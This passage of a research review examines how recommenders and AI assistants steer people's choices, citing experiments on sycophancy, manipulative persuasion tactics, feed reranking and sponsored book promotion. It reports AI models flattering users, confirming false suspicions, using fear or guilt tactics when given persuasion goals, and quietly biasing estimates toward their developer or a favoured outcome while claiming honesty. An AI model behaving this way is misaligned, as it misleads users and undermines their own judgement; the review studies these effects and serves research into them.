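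The same gap appears in video recommendation. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a recommender from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, reports that training on real users' feedback increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. The report recommends real feedback partly because a system can learn to exploit flaws in a reward model. But the simulated bookings suggest that a system can exploit flaws in users' feedback too.

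### Where flattery comes from

Researchers use "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It's an unusual kind of steering because it often makes users more confident in the views they already hold. *Position* (2026) calls it a predictable result of rewarding affirmation. The usual explanation involves reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

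Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised version of the method, the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* after training is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π<sub>base</sub> is the probability before training, *r* is the learned reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time, and agreeing earns one more point of reward. With β = 1, it will agree 40% of the time after training, and with β = 2, 65% of the time. If correcting the user earned the extra point instead, agreement would fall to 8% with β = 1. Training can therefore push either way, and a model that never agreed with the false belief would have nothing to amplify.

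Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake or for correcting it. They took a set of questions that each included a mistake and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each one. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the mistake increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

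People's own choices favour flattery only modestly overall. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices between answers. In one, people preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and many of the agreeable answers agreed with something true. The collections differed most on mistaken moral claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries who took part in a project on diverse values slightly disfavoured it.

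Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenge the usual explanation more directly. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Much of the sycophancy was present by the end of an earlier stage, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

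This is compatible with the mathematics, which allows preference training to push in either direction. It also means that a model can learn to flatter by copying example answers, without any reward for pleasing the user. Preferences may still have played an indirect part, because many of the example answers were written by larger models that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results may not hold for bigger models.

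Flattery can also increase after training has finished. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points. In a separate experiment, training a small model with a grader that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and empathy produced less than half that increase. A developer who wants less flattery therefore has to check the example answers, the grader and the user profile as well as the ratings. Yang and colleagues conclude from their evidence that if the example answers taught the flattery, the developers who chose them may be more responsible for it than the users who liked it.

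## How can steering be measured and separated from informing?

If a system has learned to steer users without being told to, researchers can't detect this by reading its instructions. They have to measure how it affects people's choices or audit what it writes.

### Measuring a shift in choices

A system's effect is the difference between what people choose after using it and what similar people choose in a baseline condition, such as a plain list or no advice. Experimenters randomly assign people to the system or the baseline so that the groups don't differ systematically in anything else.

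Suppose 20 of 100 readers pick a particular novel from a plain list, and 50 of another 100 pick it after talking to a bookshop assistant. The effect is 50% − 20% = 30 percentage points. Many researchers report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of people who picked the novel divided by the number who didn't, so

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{50/50}{20/80} = \frac{1}{0.25} = 4$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If the share of readers who pick the novel rises from 20% to 50%, the odds ratio is 4, but readers are only 2.5 times as likely to pick it. An odds ratio can also make a small change look large. If 1 reader in 100 had picked the novel from the list, an odds ratio of 4 would mean that about 4 in 100 picked it after talking to the assistant, a rise of 3 percentage points.

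The choice of baseline also affects the result. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) compares the same AI conversations with two baselines. Conversations about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale compared with an irrelevant chat, but by 5.6 points compared with a fixed list of information. For the killing of Charlie Kirk, the figures were 7.5 and 6.5. The first comparison measures the conversation's total effect, and the second measures its effect beyond that of written information. Most of the effect remained in the second comparison, though the AI may simply have chosen facts that better answered each person's doubts.

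Researchers can also calculate how often a persuader would succeed by luck. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a persuader chooses which of nine pieces of information to reveal to a "rational bot", a program with fixed preferences. The researchers at first assumed a luck rate of 10%, but a simulated persuader that revealed six pieces at random, with repeats allowed, succeeded about 7.5% of the time. A persuader who does much better than that is probably selecting information for its effect.

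### Why a shift isn't enough

The 30 extra readers may have picked the novel because the assistant told them, correctly, that it was the closest match to what they wanted. Good information changes choices, so a shift in the totals doesn't prove steering. Steering can also leave the totals unchanged, for example if an assistant pushes ten readers towards the novel and ten others away from it.

One way to measure steering is to promote items chosen at random. If the operator picks which books to promote, those books may sell better because they are better. Random selection rules out that explanation, so Salvi and colleagues used it to choose which fifth of the catalogue to sponsor. They then compared the share of people who chose a sponsored book with the 20% expected without steering. This design detects steering but is a poor measure of its harm to readers, because randomly chosen books suit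 them as well as the rest on average. Real sponsors aren't a random sample, and the ones with the weakest products may have the most reason to pay for promotion.

Another design has the same system argue both sides, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Half the gap between the two, about 13 points, measures how far people moved toward the side the model was assigned. The midpoint, a rise of less than 1 point, measures any movement that didn't depend on the side.

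When the ordinary GPT-4o was instructed to be truthful, belief rose 4.6 points if it argued for a theory and fell 11.0 points if it argued against one. Half the gap between these changes shrank to about 8 points, and their midpoint moved to about 3 points below where people had started. Since nearly all the theories were false, this downward shift would be expected if the conversations had become more informative, but the assigned side still affected belief more than the truth did.

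In that experiment, the model chose its own facts for each side. A stricter test would give both sides the same set of true facts, so that any difference in people's choices would come from selection, order and wording. The six-fact scenarios that Giannouris and colleagues used to compare summaries would suit this test, with human readers in place of the judge model. Even this test would measure only what a system can do when someone assigns it a side, not which side it favors when nobody assigns one.

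If one option is objectively best, researchers can count how many people choose it. Suppose five loans differ only in cost, and 40 of 100 borrowers choose the cheapest without help. If 70 choose it with one assistant and 25 with another, both assistants changed people's choices, but only the first helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) applies this idea to questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answer 30 questions, then discuss five of them with an AI that argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. The first four conversations give them grounds to trust or distrust the assistant, and the fifth tests how much they rely on it.

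A choice between novels or policies has no correct answer, but researchers can create one by assigning people preferences. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* does this in its second experiment, where researchers told some participants, for example, to like the safety of language models, dislike their fast development and not care about public trust. The researchers then know which proposal suits each person, though people may defend an assigned preference less stubbornly than their own. Counting correct choices also ignores how people reached them, so an assistant that frightened every borrower into taking the cheapest loan would get a perfect score.

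Finally, researchers can reveal the influence and ask people again. Salvi and colleagues let participants reconsider keeping the book once they knew which titles were sponsored. Costello and colleagues told people that the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

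After the debriefing, belief moved past where it had started, which suggests that the debriefing not only undid the influence but also persuaded people itself. The final rating therefore isn't a neutral record of what they would have thought without interference. Some people may also change their answer because they resent having been tricked, and others may keep it because they don't like admitting a mistake.

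### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They measured both people's choices and the model's tactics, and they distinguish efficacy (how far a model changes beliefs or behaviour) from propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics).

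Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the topic, they rated a policy, split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third then read flip cards. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In the "explicit" condition, the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit" condition, it received only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

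Participants then gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the favoured side. They also offered participants chances to act, such as signing a petition, seeing a financial adviser, or giving up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement. The table gives the odds ratios relative to the flip cards, with the explicit condition first in each pair.

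| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In finance and policy, the model changed beliefs more than the cards did. Its effects on behaviour were smaller, and several were too small to distinguish from chance, including all those in health.

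To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every response in the policy experiments for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses in the explicit condition and 8.8% in the non-explicit one. In simulated conversations, the rate was 22.3% when the model had only a goal and 1.9% when its instructions were simply to help the simulated person decide, which suggests that having a goal accounts for most of the 8.8%.

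Using the tactics more than three times as often made no significant difference to any of the policy outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning another group or casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant was associated with more. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting. Even so, the number of tactics in a conversation poorly predicted whether it worked.

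The tactic counts are uncertain. The judge model was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but it matched people's labels only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include many borderline cases. Othering and fear-mongering are partly matters of opinion, and the experts didn't agree closely with the judge model or the lay raters.

In the health domain, by contrast, people who talked to the non-explicit model were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards (50.0% against 57.7%, odds ratio 0.73). Participants also rated the model as less knowledgeable and more repetitive in health than in the other domains. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging.

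But the flip cards were one-sided too. In the policy experiments, all six cards argued for the side the researchers had assigned. In finance and health, three cards praised the favoured option and three criticised the other. The odds ratios therefore measure how well the chatbot steered people compared with the cards, and a ratio of 1 means it steered them about as well. The 0.73 for supplements means that the model did worse than a set of slanted reviews, which doesn't show that it left people freer to decide.

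The baseline also affects comparisons between topics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Yet in the explicit condition, it strengthened belief in 49% of the people eligible for that measure in finance, compared with 56% in policy and 59% in health. Finance has the highest odds ratio because its cards strengthened belief in only 17% of people, while the health cards did so in 58%. The health cards looked like focus group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Finance also has the highest raw percentage of flipped beliefs, which gives the conclusion some support.

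Some of the large effect in finance may have come from informing. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details, and they call their outcome "persuasive" efficacy because it includes changes produced by good arguments. It would have helped to include another group that saw balanced cards. Comparing that group with the one-sided card group would show the effect of slanted selection alone, and comparing it with the chatbot group would come closer to measuring the total effect of steering.

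The results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in the policy and health experiments, though their beliefs strengthened less often. Measuring only beliefs would have made these participants seem harder to influence.

### Auditing what systems write

Experiments like these need thousands of people, so many researchers examine only the system's outputs. One method is to change a detail of the request that shouldn't affect the answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, and varied which company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

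In another test, the user asked how many spots all living giraffes have, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million, revising its assumptions several times and settling on 36 million, while insisting that the figure was honest. Each of these estimates is plausible, so researchers can detect the bias only by comparing many answers to this request with many answers to one in which the good cause gets the money if the estimate is *above* the threshold.

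The method only works on requests with a detail that should clearly be irrelevant, and many real requests have none. If someone asks whether to invest in Anthropic, for example, the company's name is relevant because the question is about the company. Betley and colleagues also note that many of the biases were small, and that a model may pass the test because it has no preference about the outcome rather than because it keeps its preferences out of its answers.

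In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) audited the advice six models gave on 220 questions with no right answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first made each model choose a side on each question. In fresh conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other then asked the model for help thinking the question through. Two judge models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the advising model had chosen.

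Half the sum of the two scores measures how far the model favors its own position, and half the difference measures how far it follows the user. If a model scores +3 when the user agrees with it and +1 when the user disagrees, these measures are 2 and 1. A model that always backed the user completely would score +4 and −4, giving 0 and 4. The second model would pass a test for pushing its own views despite being sycophantic.

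On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 leaned towards its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. Across all topics, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the user disagreed with the model, and 16% of the time when they agreed. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never mentioned having a view of its own.

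A forced choice may not reflect a settled view, and Pradhan and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of request. No one acted on the advice, so the audit measures the slant of the replies, not their effect on readers.

### HumanAgencyBench

Other audits look for behaviour that helps users stay in control. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action. It tested 20 models on six dimensions of support for agency, with 500 simulated requests per dimension. Every answer started with ten points, and OpenAI's o3 model deducted points for listed faults.

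| Dimension | What a good answer does | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks for crucial information that the request left out | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accepts an unusual value that the user holds | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's text | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 38.7% |
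| Encourage Learning | Guides a student without giving the answer away | 30.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declines to be, say, the user's partner or financial adviser | 37.2% |

Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest of any developer's on avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that usually asked clarifying questions, but its score fell after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit.

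The dimension closest to steering is value manipulation. A simulated user might care about palindromic numbers, which read the same in both directions, and have to choose between such a number and more money. A model loses points if it steers the user towards the money. This protects people's right to unusual priorities, but an assistant might also lose points for honestly explaining what the user would give up by choosing the palindrome, which most people would call informing.

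Scoring models on whether they leave decisions to the user is more contentious. The simulated users ask the model to decide for them, giving reasons such as stress. The typical model hesitated and then recommended something, which lowered its score. But a recommendation the user asked for can be rational persuasion if the model gives honest reasons for it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users would prefer assistants that score lower.

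They also asked 468 people to assess 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the judge model, o3, scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The model was closer to the average opinion than most individuals were, but people differ a good deal about what supports agency.

Because the users are simulated, the benchmark can't show whether anyone gains more control over their life. It also gives credit for asking questions without measuring what those questions lead to, so it would miss the kind of steering that Banchio and colleagues modelled.

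### Real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), including researchers at Anthropic, studied real users instead. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

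The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For distorted beliefs, "severe" meant the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. For actions, it meant the user handed the assistant many decisions in different parts of life. On a test set, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's.

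Severe potential was rare. It was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore understates the problem for people who ask for personal advice.

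The assistant distorted users' beliefs mainly through sycophancy and seldom by making things up. Users brought a suspicion, such as that their colleagues were spying on them, and the assistant emphatically confirmed it. When users sought help with actions, they often asked for a complete message to a partner and appeared to send it unchanged. In both cases, users usually asked for what they got and seldom pushed back, so the direction came from them.

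The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken actions out of line with their values. Some wrote that they regretted a message the assistant had drafted because it hadn't sounded like them. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably minimums, because someone who regrets a message may never come back to tell the chatbot.

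The researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only for conversations that showed signs that people had acted, or made value judgements, against their own values, and many of those conversations contained expressions of regret. Users can mark a conversation down because they regret a message they sent, but not because of a false belief they still hold.

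These ratings show that an operator can't rely on thumbs ratings to find this kind of harm. They don't prove that people prefer disempowering answers to better ones, because the raters saw no alternatives and people who rate conversations may be unusual. The researchers also tested a reward model on several answers to each of 360 invented requests. It neither strongly favoured the disempowering answers nor reliably avoided them.

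The study has no baseline, so it can't show what users would have believed or done if they had asked a friend or searched the web instead. It covers one company's assistant and examines each conversation separately, so it would miss a gradual change over months. It would probably also miss the one-sided pitch for a sponsored novel, because every statement in it is true, choosing a novel is hardly a moral decision, and the reader might well give it a thumbs-up.

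## How much do recommender systems change what people choose and want?

A recommender can change what people see, click, think and continue to want. Randomised experiments give good evidence about the effects on what people see and click, and some evidence, mostly of small effects, about what they think. Hardly any of these experiments measure effects on what people continue to want.

### Hotels in random order

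The clearest evidence about clicks comes from hotel searches. For eight months from November 2012, the travel site Expedia showed some customers its usual list, with the best matches at the top, and others a list in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) studied 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them with random lists.

When hotels were listed in random order, so that position was unrelated to quality, people still clicked more on those near the top. Each place further down cut the chance of a click by about 0.19 percentage points. A hotel in the top five was about 6 points more likely to get a click than a similar one in twenty-first place or below, a large difference given that people clicked on only about 4% of the hotels on their lists. Position made no difference to whether people booked a hotel once they had opened its page, so hotels near the top sold more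 rooms only because more people looked at them.

The data include only searches with at least one click and overrepresent those that ended in a booking, so the absolute rates don't describe Expedia's customers in general. Ursu argues that the comparison between positions still holds.

Ursu also tested whether people click near the top because they assume the best hotels come first or because they don't bother to scroll. Expedia often reserved certain places, such as the fifth, for an advertisement for an unnamed hotel at a discount. The advertisement pushed the next hotel down a place without changing which hotels came before it, and people clicked on that hotel less. This suggests that effort matters more than beliefs about quality, which is some evidence against Levy's view that people follow nudges because they read them as advice. It doesn't refute his view, because a shopper might take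 sixth place as a weaker recommendation without noticing that an advertisement had taken fifth.

Ranking hotels for profit can leave customers better off than a random order would. Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, used Expedia's randomly ordered lists to model how people scroll and click, then simulated other rankings. Expedia takes a share of the price, so it gains when people book expensive rooms. But moving a hotel up the list increased demand most when the hotel was cheap or otherwise attractive, so a list topped by expensive hotels would lose bookings. Compared with random order, rankings designed for revenue raised it by up to 14.93% and left customers up to 0.92% better off, while the best possible ranking for customers would have gained them 0.98%. The result depends on how the site earns its money and doesn't extend to hotels that pay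 for a higher place.

### Why observing a feed isn't enough

When Expedia's own algorithm set the order, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. Comparison with randomly ordered lists suggests that the extra bookings per click came from the algorithm placing well-matched hotels at the top, not from the position itself. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of position at the equivalent of $1.92, while one earlier estimate made without random lists was as high as $35.

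Personalised feeds make this problem worse because the system picks items by predicting what each user already likes. If a man's feed is full of angry political posts, he may have developed a taste for them by using the feed, or the system may have picked them because he already liked such posts. The feed could look the same in both cases.

Many audits only record what a feed contains. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used a script to log in to audit accounts twice a day in November 2022 and save the first 50 tweets from both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. Comparing the two feeds shows what the algorithm adds and removes, but it measures only exposure and not changes in opinion, because a script ran the accounts.

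Recording what real users do doesn't show how much a recommender changes their choices unless something about the feed is random. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026), a study of a platform for one-off work shifts, users were about 10 percentage points less likely to favourite the sixteenth item on a list than the first. The researchers don't call this an effect of position, because the platform hadn't randomised the order and the items differed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) give another example in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through links on other sites or their own subscriptions, after many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

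Researchers at Netflix and two universities have estimated how much of the pattern is taste. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, compared how likely people are to watch a title that Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. They divided the difference into three parts:

- 51.3% was taste, because the people who got the recommendation were likelier to watch the title anyway.
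- 41.9% arose because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix chooses for it than on the average user.
- 6.8% was the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user.

Crediting the whole difference to the recommendation would therefore overestimate its effect by roughly a factor of two. The smallest part still matters, since a recommendation tripled an average user's chance of watching. The 41.9% is hard to classify as informing or steering, because telling people about a film they turn out to love does both.

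These figures come from a statistical model of two million US users, not directly from an experiment. The researchers checked the model against a test that randomly made some categories of title more or less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

### Ratings that change ratings

Recommenders often display a predicted rating, such as four and a half stars. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a 2013 paper by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, describes three laboratory experiments on whether such a rating affects people's opinion of the item. In the first two, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it. The researchers had randomly altered the system's predicted ratings, and participants' own ratings moved towards the numbers they had seen, an effect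 psychologists call anchoring.

The number was arbitrary and so unrelated to the programme's quality, which makes this a fairly clear case of influence without information. It also changed how much people said they liked the programme, which is closer to a preference than a click is. But people gave their ratings straight after the programme, and someone who rates a show more highly won't necessarily watch more of it. The effect could also mislead the operator, because a recommender will look more accurate than it is if people shift their ratings towards its predictions.

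### Turning the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less. They measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began and found no detectable effect on polarisation or political views. Other teams showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that neither change reduced polarisation.

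*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that ranking can affect people's politics. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test turning the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

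| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

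Every effect of turning the algorithm on was statistically significant, but no effect of turning it off was. Neither change affected people's party identification, wellbeing or affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other).

Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 20% more conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues think turning the algorithm on and turning it off have different effects because people follow accounts it shows them and keep following them after it is turned off. If so, Meta's algorithm may have had its effect before the experiments turned it off.

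This explanation is plausible but unproven. People on the chronological feed had actively avoided the default, so they may react differently to ranked content. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't remove the difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for personality. The shift also seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

The experiment also does not show that anyone at X wanted to make users more conservative. An earlier study found that the algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when Twitter introduced it in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company.

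### Moving particular posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X already offered. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead used software to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the software moved these posts down for some people and up for others.

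People who saw fewer such posts became about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about 2 points cooler, according to Northeastern University. The software reordered posts without removing any, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says participants couldn't notice the change. They had agreed to take part in a study, but the influence was covert at the level of individual posts. The reordering changed affective polarisation, whereas X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on it, perhaps because the researchers targeted hostile posts directly.

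In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their ordinary Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five alternatives, delivered through a browser extension. One alternative promoted posts that a classifier rated as compassionate or curious and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed.

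Across all five alternatives, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers compare this to undoing about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the US. The effect on their combined index of polarisation was tiny, at 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

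Most of the ten main outcomes showed no significant effect, including support for political violence, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news. Adding credible news to people's feeds changed their feelings about the parties, reducing polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, without any detectable gain in knowledge, even though it looks like a way of informing them.

Six months of these feeds had no larger effect than ten days of Piccardi and colleagues' reordering. The two teams tested different changes and used slightly different measures, but these results don't suggest that such effects keep growing. The effects could still be larger on a real platform, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and the study couldn't test how politicians and journalists would write if the whole platform rewarded different posts.

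### When an effect lasts, what has changed?

The field experiment with temporarily boosted videos, mentioned earlier, was meant to help people sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes how a large Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked those clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. In a sample of 200,000 people, half of them from that tenth, the boost increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% that week, and use stayed higher for several weeks.

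It's unlikely that the clips changed people's tastes this much. Only 18.5% of the people in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, and the boost stopped for each person after their first reminder. The researchers think the recommender had learned that some of these people already liked celebrity videos more than it had predicted, so the lasting change may have been in the software rather than the users.

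Experiments can't establish a preference shift just by showing that people's behaviour stays different while the recommender keeps running. Researchers would have to remove the recommender afterwards, or give everyone the same one, and see whether people still chose differently. Gauthier and colleagues came closest to this by checking, at the end of their experiment, what each person's chronological feed would contain, which depends on the accounts that person follows. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who weren't switched.

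That is a lasting change in what people chose to see, although following an account takes one tap and may not reflect a deep change in taste. Other studies often use a chronological feed as a baseline, but if the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, comparing that feed with the algorithmic one will understate the algorithm's effect. None of these experiments tracked tastes for years, so none directly tests the theory that recommenders gradually make their users easier to please.

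### What people click and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement reflects what people want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user about each tweet. The study compared the two sets within each person at a single moment, rather than comparing randomly assigned groups.

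Tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm were angrier than those in the chronological selection (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile towards the other political side (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Overall, users were slightly more likely to say they wanted tweets like the algorithm's (0.06), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (0.18). Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm.

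The gap between what people engage with and what they say they want doesn't prove that the algorithm changed anyone's choices. People look at upsetting things even without a recommender, as drivers do when they pass a crash, and someone can reply angrily to a post without wanting to see more like it. The survey answers may also be misleading, because people can easily tell a researcher they'd like less outrage even if they wouldn't.

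But a feed ranked to hold attention steers people towards spending more time on the site whether or not they endorse what it shows them. The gap is evidence that this steering goes against what users say they want, at least for political posts.

Ranking by what users say they want would also steer them. When Milli and colleagues reranked the same tweets this way, the feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they couldn't tell whether users would have welcomed civil posts from their opponents.

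Stray and colleagues found a conflict in the other direction. Users reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The feed with extra news scored worst, at 0.068, but also reduced polarisation the most. An operator that ranked posts only by what users say they enjoy would probably drop that feed, and one that kept it would be steering users for a purpose other than their satisfaction.

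## How much do AI assistants change people's choices, and do people notice?

Changes to social media feeds moved people's political feelings by a point or two on a 100-point scale. In experiments, AI assistants have shifted people's choices by almost 40 percentage points, though nearly always because researchers had told the assistant which way to push. Many people didn't notice the push, and those who did were often swayed anyway.

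### Sponsored books in a chat window

In the most detailed test of commercial steering, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick one book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were sponsored, so readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The researchers tried five kinds of promotion on different groups.

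| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
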